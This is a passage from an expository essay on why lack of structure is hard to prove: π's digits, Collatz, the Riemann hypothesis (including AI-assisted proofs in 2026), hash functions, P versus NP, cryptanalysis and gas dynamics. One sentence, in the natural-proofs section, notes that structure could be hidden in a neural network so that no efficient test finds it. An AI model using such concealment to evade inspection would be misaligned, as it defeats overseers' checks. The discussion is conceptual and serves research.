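Mathematicians who study π or the prime numbers can't choose a convenient object either. ARC gives two such examples from pure mathematics: whether the digits of π are as evenly mixed as random digits, and the Collatz conjecture, which concerns a simple rule for whole numbers. In both cases, an estimate that assumes randomness predicts the answer and agrees with every computation so far, but nobody has found a proof. The primes were in the same position until November 2026, when a mathematician working with an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis.

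### The digits of π

A number is normal in base 10 if, in the long run, every block of digits appears in its decimal expansion as often as it would among random digits. Each digit must appear a tenth of the time, each pair, such as 37, a hundredth of the time, and each block of k digits a fraction 10⁻ᵏ of the time. A number is called normal, with no base named, if it meets the corresponding condition in every base.

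Émile Borel proved in 1909 that almost all numbers are normal, which means a number picked at random between 0 and 1 is normal with probability 1. In a million random digits, the share of 7s falls outside the range from 9.8% to 10.2% less than once in a billion tries. This chance shrinks so fast with more digits that the chances for all greater lengths add up to almost nothing. The same is true of every other digit or block of digits, in every base. Like Erdős's argument about graphs, Borel's proof doesn't produce an example of a normal number.

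Mathematicians have since constructed some normal numbers. In 1933 David Champernowne proved that 0.123456789101112…, which lists the whole numbers in order, is normal in base 10. Alan Turing left an unpublished method for computing a number that is normal in every base, and in 2007 Becher, Figueira and Picchi completed the proof that it works. Normality is a weak standard for lack of structure, because anyone can predict every digit of Champernowne's number, yet nobody has proved that π meets it.

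Yasumasa Kanada's team computed more than a trillion decimal digits of π in 2002. In a trillion random digits, each digit would occur about 100 billion times, give or take 300,000. The digit 8 deviated most in π, occurring 791,469 times more than expected. Taking all ten digits together, random digits would deviate at least as much as π's do about 9% of the time, so the counts give no reason to doubt that π is normal.

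Mathematicians have proved far less. Johann Lambert showed in 1761 that π is irrational, so its digits never settle into a repeating block, and at least two different digits occur infinitely often. But nobody has proved that any particular digit does, so nobody can rule out that the 7s stop at some point. In 2020 Doron Zeilberger and Wadim Zudilin proved a limit on how closely fractions can approximate π. It implies that, for large enough n, at most about 6.1n zeros in a row can come right after the nth digit. That limit would still allow six trillion zeros right after the first trillion digits.

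In 2001, David Bailey and Richard Crandall found a possible way to prove that π is normal. They defined a simple sequence in which each term is 16 times the one before plus a small correction, with the whole-number part dropped. If the terms spread evenly between 0 and 1, π is normal in base 16, and therefore in base 2. But the even spread is another claim that a fixed rule behaves as if at random, and nobody can prove it. No proof that π is normal seems to have appeared even among the hundreds of AI results of autumn 2026.

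### A random walk with no randomness in it

The Collatz rule is to halve a positive whole number if it is even, and to multiply it by 3 and add 1 if it is odd. Starting from 7, the odd numbers reached by repeating the rule are 7, 11, 17, 13, 5 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1. By 2025 David Barina had confirmed this by computer for every starting number up to 2⁷¹, or about 2.4 × 10²¹.

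A short estimate suggests that it should be true. If n is odd, 3n + 1 is even. Suppose that the number of times it can be halved is as random as coin tosses would make it, so that it is 1 half of the time, 2 a quarter of the time, 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. The average is then

1 × ½ + 2 × ¼ + 3 × ⅛ + … = 2.

A typical step from one odd number to the next therefore multiplies by 3 and divides by 2², which is a factor of about 3/4. After 100 such steps the number has typically shrunk to about 3 × 10⁻¹³ of its starting size. (The 3/4 is a geometric mean, the right kind of average for repeated multiplication. The ordinary mean of the factors is exactly 1.)

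The same estimate applies to negative numbers, but the matching conjecture is false for them. Starting from −5, the rule gives −14, −7, −20, −10 and then −5 again, so it never reaches −1. The estimate describes typical behaviour and can't exclude a loop like this one, or a single starting number from which the sequence grows forever.

The coin tosses are also a fair description for only a limited time. The first few halving counts depend only on the last binary digits of the start. If someone picks a start at random among all numbers with up to d binary digits, those digits act as real coin tosses until the process has used them all. Each odd step uses two digits on average, so they last for about d/2 odd steps, by which time the number has shrunk from n to about n^0.79. Ivan Korec proved in 1994 that almost every start falls about this far. After that, the digits already used determine every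 step, so assuming more randomness is no longer justified.

Terence Tao got past this point in 2019. He compared the numbers at which different starts first fall below a threshold, and showed that these are spread out in nearly the same way whichever range the starts come from, so the argument can be repeated with new starts. He proved that for any function that grows without limit, however slowly, almost every start n eventually reaches a number below the function's value at n. "Almost every" allows infinitely many exceptions, as long as they become vanishingly rare, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that any start reaches 1.

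A result of September 2026 covers fewer starts but follows them all the way to 1. According to ProofAtlas, a website for mathematics done with AI agents, Lech Mazur proved that at least a fixed fraction of starts n reach 1 within 10.46 ln n steps. The random estimate is almost the same. On average, each multiplication is followed by two halvings, and these three steps together lower the logarithm by ln(4/3), so a typical start should need 3/ln(4/3) ln n steps, or about 10.43 ln n. The proven upper limit is therefore within half a per cent of the random estimate, but only for some fraction of all starts. ProofAtlas still lists the full conjecture as open.

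John Conway showed in 1972 that no general method can settle such questions. He considered rules that multiply n by a fraction that depends on the remainder when n is divided by some fixed number. Such rules can do arithmetic. For example, the rule "multiply by 3/2 while the number is even" adds the exponents in 108, which is 2² × 3³, by turning it into 162 and then 243, which is 3⁵. With enough fractions, a rule of this kind can imitate any computer program and reach 1 exactly when the program stops. Turing had proved that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program stops, so none can decide whether an arbitrary rule of this kind takes a given starting number to 1.

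Unlike Chaitin's theorem, this doesn't rule out proofs in particular cases, and there may be one for the Collatz rule itself. But that proof couldn't rely only on Collatz being a simple rule with halving and multiplication, because the same argument would then apply to rules of that kind that run entire computer programs while appearing random.

### The Riemann hypothesis as a claim about coin flips

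The primes also follow from a short definition and look irregular. One way to measure their irregularity is the Möbius function, μ(n). It is 0 if a square larger than 1 divides n. Otherwise it is +1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. So μ(6) = 1, μ(7) = −1 and μ(12) = 0. Let M(x) be the sum of μ(n) for all n up to x. If the signs were coin flips, M(x) would typically be of about the size of √x, and it is at most about that size in these examples:

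| x | M(x) | √x |
|---|---|---|
| 10² | 1 | 10 |
| 10⁴ | −23 | 100 |
| 10⁶ | 212 | 1,000 |
| 10⁸ | 1,928 | 10,000 |
| 10¹⁰ | −33,722 | 100,000 |
| 10¹² | 62,366 | 1,000,000 |

Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeta function, whose zeros control how the primes are distributed. Each zero contributes a wave to M(x), and if the zero has real part β, the wave grows like x^β. According to the hypothesis, β is 1/2 for every zero except some harmless ones at negative even numbers. J. E. Littlewood proved in 1912 that this is equivalent to a statement about cancellation: for every exponent a above 1/2, there is a constant C such that

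|M(x)| ≤ C xᵃ for all x ≥ 1.

The signs therefore cancel about as well as coin flips for every x. For more than a century, mathematicians could prove much less than the evidence suggested. They knew from the 1890s that M(x) becomes small compared with x, but they could not rule out growth as fast as x^0.9999.

The first large improvement came in October 2026, when an AI from OpenAI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which replaces 1/2 with some exponent below 1. The number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from this one. Human experts have worked through the proof, which uses no new concepts but combines known ones in an unexpected way.

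### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis he had developed with the company's AI model, Claude. IANS (2026), an Indian news agency, described the release as a four-page note and nearly 17.4 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Alpöge said the work also covers Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe how primes are distributed among the possible remainders after division by a fixed number.

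Checking the proof took about a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, which protects against a flaw in Lean's logic.

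By contrast, on the same day the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Brian Conrad had been reading the proof for months. Within about eight hours of the posting, other readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

Alpöge's proof had no readable version at release. He first said a written-out version would be more than 250,000 pages long, then said that this was a joke and the real figure was about 60,000 (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). At five minutes a page, reading it would take about two and a half working years. Experts could not follow the outline in the note. "The only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization," one said, according to *Transformation*,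 Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI.

A deep claim about a lack of structure can therefore have a proof, even if the claim covers infinitely many cases and people failed to prove it for 167 years. The first proof's length of seventeen million lines is harder to interpret, because Alpöge expects most of it to turn out to be unnecessary and nobody knows how short the shortest proof is.

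The proof also depends on a great deal of structure. Alpöge describes it as a descendant of an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a simpler relative of the hypothesis. Stepanov's argument bounds the number of x for which f(x) is a square, where f is a polynomial and all numbers are remainders after division by a large prime p. If squares occurred at random, this number would be about half of all x, with an error of around √p. Stepanov built a second polynomial that has a zero, repeated m times, at every such x. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so there are at most d/m such x. This one bound covers every possible pattern among the squares, as the rank did for Ihringer and Mattheus's graphs. For ordinary whole numbers, the difficulty was finding a substitute for repeated zeros.

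### A pattern that held for every number tested

In the table above, M(x) never exceeds √x. In 1897 Franz Mertens conjectured that it never does for any x above 1, which would have implied the Riemann hypothesis. Computers have since checked the claim up to 10¹⁶. Between x = 200 and that limit, the size of M(x) stays below 60% of √x.

Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the conjecture in 1985 without finding a specific counterexample. They calculated the first 2,000 zeros of the zeta function to about 100 decimal places and studied the waves that the zeros contribute to M(x)/√x. These waves have different frequencies and usually cancel, so Odlyzko and te Riele searched for places where many of the strongest ones nearly line up. They proved that M(x) exceeds 1.06√x for some x and falls below −1.009√x for others. In 2006 Tadej Kotnik and te Riele showed that the first exception comes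 before e raised to the power 1.59 × 10⁴⁰, but no computer could test every number up to that bound.

The waves are much like the thousand small inputs to the curve detector. They nearly always cancel, and 10¹⁶ tests found no exception, but the harmful alignment exists because the waves continue forever, which gives even an extremely unlikely coincidence time to happen. By contrast, if a network has a limited set of inputs, its worst case may never occur.

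The Mertens conjecture is not evidence against assuming randomness, however. With probability 1, the running total after x real coin flips exceeds √x for infinitely many x, so someone who had trusted the coin-flip model over the computations would have correctly predicted that the conjecture was false.

The last digits of consecutive primes are a better example of the model failing. In 2016 Robert Lemke Oliver and Kannan Soundararajan reported that among the first 100 million primes, a prime ending in 1 is followed by another prime ending in 1 only about 18.5% of the time. A quarter of the time would seem natural, since primes above 5 end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 about equally often. The bias fades slowly for larger primes, and an older conjecture about prime patterns explains it. But people had studied the primes for more than two thousand years before anyone described it, which is a reason for caution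 about any remainder that merely looks random.

### Splitting an object into structure and noise

Mathematicians do have a general strategy for proofs of this kind, which Tao calls the dichotomy between structure and randomness. They write an object as the sum of two parts,

f = f_structured + f_random,

where the structured part has a short description and the other part has almost no correlation with any pattern that matters for the question. They calculate the effect of the structured part exactly and prove that the effect of the other part is small.

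The simplest case concerns three equally spaced numbers, such as 5, 9 and 13. Suppose a set contains a tenth of the whole numbers below some large N, and the numbers are arranged in a circle, so that 0 follows N − 1. If the set were random, a fraction 0.1³ = 0.001 of all equally spaced triples would lie entirely inside it. To check whether a particular set behaves this way, a computer can quickly measure its correlation with every regular wave around the circle. If c is the largest correlation, the true fraction differs from 0.001 by at most 0.1c. So if c is below 0.005, the set contains at least half as many triples as a random one would.

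This bound holds even if the set isn't random in any other respect. The squares of the correlations total at most 0.1, so the bound doesn't have to add up the worst case for every wave. For the same reason, at most 4,000 waves can have a correlation of 0.005 or more, however large N is. A large correlation is structure that the prover can use. Klaus Roth proved in 1953 that if some wave has a large correlation, the set must be denser than average along some shorter run of equally spaced numbers. The prover can repeat the argument on that run, but this must eventually end because the density can't exceed 100%.

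Gross and colleagues split their transformer's matrices in a similar way, but for deep networks with ReLUs, nobody has found an equally useful counterpart to the largest correlation.

Which patterns matter depends on the question. For counting sets of four equally spaced numbers, checking for regular waves isn't enough. Consider the numbers n for which the fractional part of n²√2 is below 0.1. This set has almost no correlation with any regular wave, but it contains a different number of equally spaced quadruples than a random set of the same size would, because the squares of four equally spaced numbers always satisfy a fixed equation. Timothy Gowers found how to handle such cases around 2000. In 2004 Ben Green and Tao used the structure-and-randomness strategy to prove that the primes contain equally spaced runs of every length. By 2012 they and Tamar Ziegler could count nearly every pattern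 in the primes that leaves at least two free choices, such as the first number and the spacing.

Twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13, leave only one free choice, and the strategy doesn't work for them. If primes were random apart from obvious restrictions such as being odd, there would be infinitely many twins. Yitang Zhang showed in 2013 that infinitely many pairs of primes are less than 70 million apart, and other mathematicians soon lowered this to 246. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录！北大数学07级苏炜杰：很震撼* (2026), Julia Stadlmann lowered it to 240 on 31 August 2026, the company Axiom's AI to 212 on 3 September, and OpenAI's GPT-6 to 186 a few hours later. A gap of 2 still seems to be unproved.

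Part of the difficulty is that sieves, the main tool for finding primes close together, can't rule out a pattern that would prevent twin primes. A sieve removes multiples of small primes and counts the numbers that remain, but it can't distinguish those with an odd number of prime factors from those with an even number. Suppose that whenever n and n + 2 both remain, one has an odd number of prime factors and the other an even number. Primes have one prime factor each, so no such pair could be twin primes. Nobody believes the whole numbers follow this pattern, but a sieve would produce the same counts if they did.

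## Why has no one proved that a hash function has no weakness?

Unlike the primes, cryptographic hash functions are designed to look random. Cryptographers can throw away any design that shows a pattern, but they can't prove that the functions they keep have no weakness. A hash function turns a message of any length into a short string of bits, called its hash. SHA-256, one of the most widely used, always produces 256 bits. If a downloaded file has the hash that the publisher announced, it is almost certainly the file that the publisher released.

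### What a hash function has to withstand

An attacker must not be able to find a message with a given hash, or a second message with the same hash as a given message. It should even be infeasible to find a collision, which is any two messages that share a hash. Collisions must exist, because there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ messages of 1,000 bits and only 2²⁵⁶ hashes. On average, 2⁷⁴⁴ of these messages share each hash.

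An attacker who hashes random messages with SHA-256 needs about 2¹²⁸ of them before two have the same hash. At a billion billion messages a second, that takes about ten trillion years. No method does better against a truly random function, so anything much faster has to exploit a regularity in SHA-256. Calling a hash function secure therefore means claiming that no efficient method finds structure in it that is useful to an attacker. The function can still have other structure, and SHA-256 does, since a few pages are enough to describe it.

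Even stating the claim takes some care, because for any fixed hash function there is a very fast program that prints a collision. Two colliding messages exist, and a program could simply store them. Nobody has found such a program for SHA-256. Theorists avoid the problem by considering a large family of hash functions and requiring that no single efficient program finds collisions for more than a tiny fraction of them.

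### Why a proof would settle P versus NP

A function is one-way if a computer can calculate it quickly, but no efficient program can find an input that produces a given output, except in a negligible fraction of cases. Secure hash functions are one-way. Proving that a one-way function exists would also prove that P ≠ NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. NP is the class whose proposed solutions it can check that fast.

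Suppose P = NP and an attacker wants a 1,000-bit message with a particular hash. The attacker asks whether any such message starts with 0. This question is in NP, because anyone can check a proposed message by hashing it, so a fast program could answer it. If the answer is yes, the attacker next asks about messages that start with 00, and otherwise about those that start with 10. After a thousand questions, the attacker has the whole message. The same method works for every function that is quick to compute, so if P = NP, there are no one-way functions.

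P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote about it in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP but doesn't expect to live to see a proof "by man or machine". A proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including neural networks with every possible set of weights. One reader objected that the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, also seemed to require ruling out every possible arrangement, yet mathematicians eventually proved it.

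AI has not changed this so far. OpenAI's release of October 2026 settled 372 major open problems, but according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), none of the results brought P versus NP any closer to being solved.

Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not be enough for cryptography. It would show that every fast program fails on some inputs, whereas a one-way function has to be hard to reverse for nearly all of them. P and NP are also defined by how running time grows as problems get larger, so the proof would not apply to a function of fixed size such as SHA-256. To prove that such a function is hard to reverse, someone would have to show that any circuit of logic gates that reverses it needs an enormous number of gates. As recently as 2022, the best bound of this kind for any explicitly described function was about 3.1 gates per input bit. That is about 3,100 gates for 1,000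 bits, while just computing SHA-256 on one block of a message takes more than 100,000.

### Moving the difficulty somewhere else

What cryptographers usually prove is a reduction: if someone could break this system, they could also solve that problem, which experts have long failed to solve. One hash function with such a proof takes two whole numbers a and b and computes

h(a, b) = gᵃ × uᵇ,

keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime. The numbers g and u are public, and u is gˢ for some s that nobody knows. Finding s is the discrete logarithm problem. Suppose that someone finds a collision between (a, b) and (c, d). Then a + sb and c + sd must be equal, up to a multiple of a known number q, and solving for s gives

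s = (a − c) / (d − b),

with the division also done in remainders after dividing by q. With toy values of g = 2, u = 13, a prime of 23 and q = 11, the pairs (1, 3) and (4, 1) both have the hash 1. The formula gives 3/2, which is 7 in remainders after division by 11, and 2⁷ does leave a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. Anyone who can find collisions can therefore compute discrete logarithms.

The proof is short and complete, but it only shows that breaking the hash function is as hard as solving the discrete logarithm problem, which no one has proved to be hard. Peter Shor found in 1994 that a large quantum computer could solve that problem quickly. The function is also far too slow for everyday use.

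Cryptographers have reduced the security of SHA-256 only to the security of one of its parts. The function processes a message in blocks of 512 bits, mixing each into a running state of 256 bits. Ralph Merkle and Ivan Damgård proved in 1989 that for functions built like this, any collision in the whole function contains a collision in the step that mixes in a single block. People trust that step because more than two decades of attacks on the full step have failed. The step has 64 rounds, and in 2024 researchers produced a collision for a version with 31.

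A reduction supports its conclusion only if its assumption holds. Since 1999, theorists had derived many results from the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns a standard NP problem, deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of simple conditions. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm for this problem takes at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables, where c is a positive constant. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) recounts that OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. The reductions remain valid, but they no longer give any reason to believe their conclusions. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) describes lowering his estimate of the probability that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after this refutation.

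### Treating the hash as a random function

For many practical systems, cryptographers have no reduction to a standard problem. Instead, they prove the system secure assuming that its hash function is a truly random function, which everyone can query but nobody can predict. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway proposed this method in 1993. It closely resembles what ARC wants to do with the unexplained parts of a network, and it has a longer track record.

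The assumption that a hash function behaves like a random function is literally false, because a hash function is a short program. The difference sometimes matters in practice. SHA-256 processes messages block by block, and its output is also its running state. Someone who knows the hash and length of a secret message can therefore continue the computation and get the hash of a longer message that begins with the secret one, which would be impossible with a random function. MD5, an older hash function, has the same property, and in 2009 Thai Duong and Juliano Rizzo used it to forge requests to the photo site Flickr.

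In 1998, Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi showed that some systems are secure if their hash function is assumed to be random, but insecure with any real hash function. These systems work normally unless a user submits a program that correctly predicts the hash function's outputs, in which case they reveal the secret key. Nobody can write such a program for a random function, but a real hash function's own code is one. Many cryptographers saw this result as a curiosity because nobody would build such a system.

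In January 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov found a similar failure in a standard system for proving that a long computation gave a certain result, so that others can check the proof without repeating the computation. In the original version, the checker asks the prover about one randomly chosen point. Almost any point would expose a false claim, and the prover must commit to the claim before learning which point the checker will choose. The Fiat–Shamir method, from 1986, removes the need for a live checker by using a hash of the prover's messages to choose the point. If the hash function is random, cheating remains infeasible.

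The attack uses a computation that contains the hash function. As it runs, the computation finds which point the hash will select and adjusts its own output so that a false claim passes the check at that point. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed that this works for every choice of hash function. For any program and any false output, they could also rewrite the program without changing what it computed, then produce an accepted proof that it gave the false output.

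Such an attack would exploit a relation between the hash function and the computation, which were assumed to be unrelated. It would not require a flaw in SHA-256 itself. Restricting the system to computations too simple to contain the hash function would block this particular attack, but designers can exclude a relation only if they know about it. Cryptographers still rely on the random-function assumption because attacks of this kind on carefully designed systems have been rare.

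### Why the usual proofs of hardness would break cryptography

In 1994, Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found a reason why it is so difficult to prove that a function is hard to compute. Their theorem concerns functions that take n bits and output 0 or 1. Such a function can be written as a table of its 2ⁿ outputs, which for n = 20 is about a million bits. To prove that a function is hard, one shows that no small circuit computes it. Razborov and Rudich noticed that nearly all known proofs of this kind used some property of tables for which three things hold:

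- A computer can check whether a table has the property in a time polynomial in the length of the table.
- A noticeable fraction of all possible tables have the property.
- No function with a small circuit has the property.

They called such proofs natural. Even when a proof is about a single function f, it is hard to avoid using a property that many tables have. Let g be a random function, and let h be the function that outputs 1 when f and g disagree and 0 otherwise. Then h is also a random function, and g and h together determine f. If both had small circuits, so would f, so for every choice of g, at least one of the two needs a circuit about half as large as f does. This means that at least half of all functions need circuits about that large. A measure of difficulty that is high for f will therefore usually be high for random functions too.

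A pseudorandom function is a quickly computable rule with a secret key, whose outputs no efficient program can tell from those of a random function. Whatever the key, the rule has a small circuit, so its table never has the property. If half of all random tables have the property, the chance that 20 random tables would all lack it is less than one in a million. An observer can therefore tell the pseudorandom function from a random one by checking 20 tables made with different keys. For tables of a million bits, a check whose running time is the square of the table's length takes about a trillion steps, while trying every 128-bit key would take 2¹²⁸ trials.

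A natural proof that some function is hard would thus provide a way to break pseudorandom functions. If strong enough pseudorandom functions exist, as most cryptographers believe, no natural proof can show that an NP problem needs circuits of more than polynomial size. The hardness that cryptographers hope for would therefore rule out the most obvious ways of proving it.

Pseudorandom functions also limit what a general test for structure could do, because no efficient test can detect the short rule behind one. Someone could similarly hide structure in a neural network so that no efficient test finds it.

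The theorem does not rule out other kinds of proof, and in November 2026 one of them succeeded on a related problem. The determinant of a square table of numbers is a sum of products, some with plus signs and some with minus signs. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it is ad − bc. The permanent is the same sum with only plus signs, ad + bc. The determinant is easy to compute even for large tables because of shortcuts that depend on the minus signs. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that no polynomial-size circuit made only of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a statement known as VP ≠ VNP.

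Both proofs end with diagonalization, an old technique for constructing something that differs from every candidate on a list. Aaronson thinks this is how they avoid the obstacle that Razborov and Rudich found. But Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) points out that circuits limited to addition and multiplication may be much weaker than ordinary ones, and that the proof provides no technique for ordinary computation. Aaronson raised his probability that P ≠ NP by one percentage point, to 96%.

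### Weaknesses that took years to find

Without proofs, cryptographers have to rely on nobody having found a weakness. Ronald Rivest published MD5 in 1991. Changing one bit of a message normally changes about half the bits of its hash, because the difference spreads from step to step. In 2004, Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues produced collisions, which are pairs of different messages with the same hash, by choosing messages whose differences cancelled out during the computation. By 2012, the makers of the Flame spyware had used an MD5 collision to forge a Microsoft signature.

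SHA-1, which the US government published in 1995, took longer to break. Wang and two colleagues described a theoretical attack in 2005, and in 2017 researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different PDF files with the same hash. Finding them took about 2⁶³ hash computations, roughly 100,000 times fewer than brute force would have needed.

SIKE, an encryption system meant to resist quantum computers, was based on a 2011 design. In July 2022 the US standards agency NIST advanced it to the next round of its selection process. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. Using SIKE required publishing some extra information about the secret, and people had assumed this information was harmless. Castryck and Decru used it to check guesses at the secret piece by piece, with the help of a theorem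 that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, 14 years before the design.

AI models now find such structure too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that in July 2026 researchers used the company's AI model to find a much better attack on HAWK, a digital signature system that NIST was considering as a standard. The lattice behind HAWK, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, turned out to have a symmetry that an attacker could exploit. According to the news site CyberScoop, the attack halves HAWK's effective key strength, so its keys would need to be twice as long.

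The largest such discovery made public concerns lattices with built-in structure. A general lattice in 256 dimensions takes 65,536 numbers to describe. In the lattices that NIST's standards use, each row of a block of numbers is the row above shifted by one place, with one sign changed, so 256 numbers describe the whole block. This makes the systems much more efficient. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the best practical attacks ignore this structure.

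On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that does exploit it. For lattices made of a fixed number of blocks of size n, its running time grows roughly like n^(log n). Ignoring constants, that is 2¹⁰⁰ for n = 1,024 and 2⁴⁰⁰ for n of about a million. Cryptographers had expected the exponent of 2 to grow in proportion to n.

This does not break the standards. They keep n at 256 and add blocks for greater security, which makes the new algorithm much slower. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers estimates that the algorithm would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the smallest versions, vastly more computation than older attacks need. The panel expects the algorithm to improve, but doesn't know whether any improvement will threaten real systems. It recommends continuing the move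 to the new standards while standardising systems with different mathematical foundations. NIST (2026) assessed the results on 3 December and "remains confident" in its standards.

Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, and the panel also counts the AI's failure to find one as meaningful evidence for their security. Such evidence is stronger the harder someone has searched, so the panel asked AI companies to publish what they tried and how much effort they put in.

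Some weaknesses remain secret. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), US officials warned on 2 December that AI companies had made discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use but pose no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic said that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". *Cryptography Primer* (Computational Complexity, 2026) says they almost certainly do not affect secure hash functions.

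### An observer with very little memory

Lack of structure is much easier to prove when the observer is weak. L is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, which is a small multiple of 20 bits for a million-bit input. BPL is the class it can solve with the same amount of memory if it can also toss coins and make occasional errors. For example, a program can find out whether two rooms in a maze are connected by wandering at random for long enough, keeping track of only its current room and the number of steps. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof that L = BPL, which means that any problem a program can solve this way with coin tosses can also be solved without them, using only a constant factor more memory. The result is in the *OpenAI Math Collection*, and Computational Complexity's *Complexity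 and Lean* (2026) notes that a version in Lean followed.

A generator that Noam Nisan designed in 1990 shows why proofs are easier when the program being tested against has little memory. Suppose a program has 20 bits of memory and reads a long random string in blocks of 300 bits, seeing each block only once. Nisan's generator picks one block x and a simple scrambling function h at random, and outputs x followed by h(x). The second block depends completely on the first. But the program keeps only its 20-bit state after reading x, so it can detect the relation only through its states before, between and after the two blocks. There are at most 2⁶⁰ combinations of three states. For each combination, the chance that h shifts its probability by more than 2⁻¹⁰⁰, compared with truly random blocks, is below 2⁻¹⁰⁰. These chances add up to less than one in a trillion, so a random h will almost certainly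 work for all the combinations at once.

Each additional scrambling function doubles the length of the output. With 20 of them, about 12,300 random bits become more than 300 million bits that the program can't distinguish from random ones. The proof needs no unproved assumption, and it covers every program with 20 bits of memory, including those nobody has thought of.

The same argument is useless against an attacker with a gigabyte of memory, because that memory has 2^(8 billion) possible states. For the sum of the chances to stay small, each block would have to be longer than a gigabyte. The method also works poorly for neural networks, because a layer of a thousand neurons with 16-bit activations can pass 16,000 bits about its input to the next layer.

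## Can physicists prove that a gas spreads through a room?

A gas released in one half of a room soon fills the whole room. By June 2024, mathematicians had proved this for a few special models. That month, ARC nevertheless listed it, "in some formal model", among the phenomena that seem to come from a lack of structure and whose proof is "considered out-of-reach". Two months later, three mathematicians proved much more.

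The usual model treats molecules as hard spheres, identical balls that move in straight lines and bounce off each other without losing energy. When two balls with velocities v and w touch, they exchange the parts of their velocities that lie along the line between their centres. If ω is an arrow of length 1 along that line, the new velocities are

v′ = v − ((v − w)·ω)ω and w′ = w + ((v − w)·ω)ω.

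Nothing in this model is random. The starting positions and velocities determine everything that follows.

From some starting arrangements, the gas never spreads. Suppose all the balls are in the left half of a room with a flat floor and ceiling, and every ball moves exactly vertically, in columns that do not touch. The balls bounce up and down forever, and the right half stays empty. A proof has to deal with this exception and every less obvious one, in a system as large as the roughly 7 × 10²⁶ molecules in a room three metres high, wide and long.

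### Unrelated until they collide

In 1872 Ludwig Boltzmann found a way to avoid following individual molecules. He described the gas by f, the density of molecules at each place with each velocity, and assumed that two molecules about to collide are unrelated. Physicists call this assumption molecular chaos. It makes the rate of collisions between molecules with velocities v and w proportional to the product f(v)f(w), which leads to the Boltzmann equation:

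∂f/∂t + v·∇f = ∫∫ [f(v′)f(w′) − f(v)f(w)] ((v − w)·ω)₊ dω dw.

The left side describes molecules in free flight. On the right, f(v′)f(w′) accounts for collisions that give a molecule the velocity v, and f(v)f(w) accounts for collisions that change a molecule's velocity from v to another value. The last factor is larger for pairs that approach each other faster and zero for pairs moving apart.

Boltzmann showed that under this equation the entropy of the gas, the integral of −f log f, never falls. In a closed room it normally rises until the gas has the same density and temperature everywhere.

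Molecular chaos applies only to molecules that have not yet collided. After they collide, their velocities are related. For example, if a ball hits an identical stationary ball off-centre, the two always move off at right angles.

### Running the gas backwards

In 1876, Josef Loschmidt objected that if a gas spreads from the left half of a room for a minute and the velocity of every ball is then reversed, the whole gas will be back in the left half after another minute. The collision rule works equally well backwards, so each ball retraces its path and each collision undoes an earlier one.

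The reversed gas has the same density and temperature everywhere as the spread-out gas. But the balls about to collide have already collided with each other, and their velocities are related in exactly the way needed to undo those collisions. Since the reversed state is a possible starting state, no theorem can show that a gas spreads from every starting state.

Such states are extremely rare. If someone places N tiny balls at random in the room, the chance that they are all in the left half is 2⁻ᴺ, or about 10⁻³⁰ for 100 balls. Because the motion of hard spheres preserves volume in the space of all possible states, the chance that the balls will all be in the left half a minute later is also 2⁻ᴺ.

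This doesn't prove that a gas spreads. States in which the gas starts in the left half are just as rare, so the calculation would still hold if the gas never spread from most of them. A proof has to show that the gas spreads from nearly all of these states.

### Lanford's theorem

Oscar Lanford gave the first such proof in 1975, for a very dilute gas and a very short time. His theorem applies in the limit where the number of balls N grows and their diameter ε shrinks while Nε² stays fixed. If the diameter halves, there are four times as many balls, and together they take up half as much space. Each ball still collides about as often as before, because the cross-section of its path is proportional to ε².

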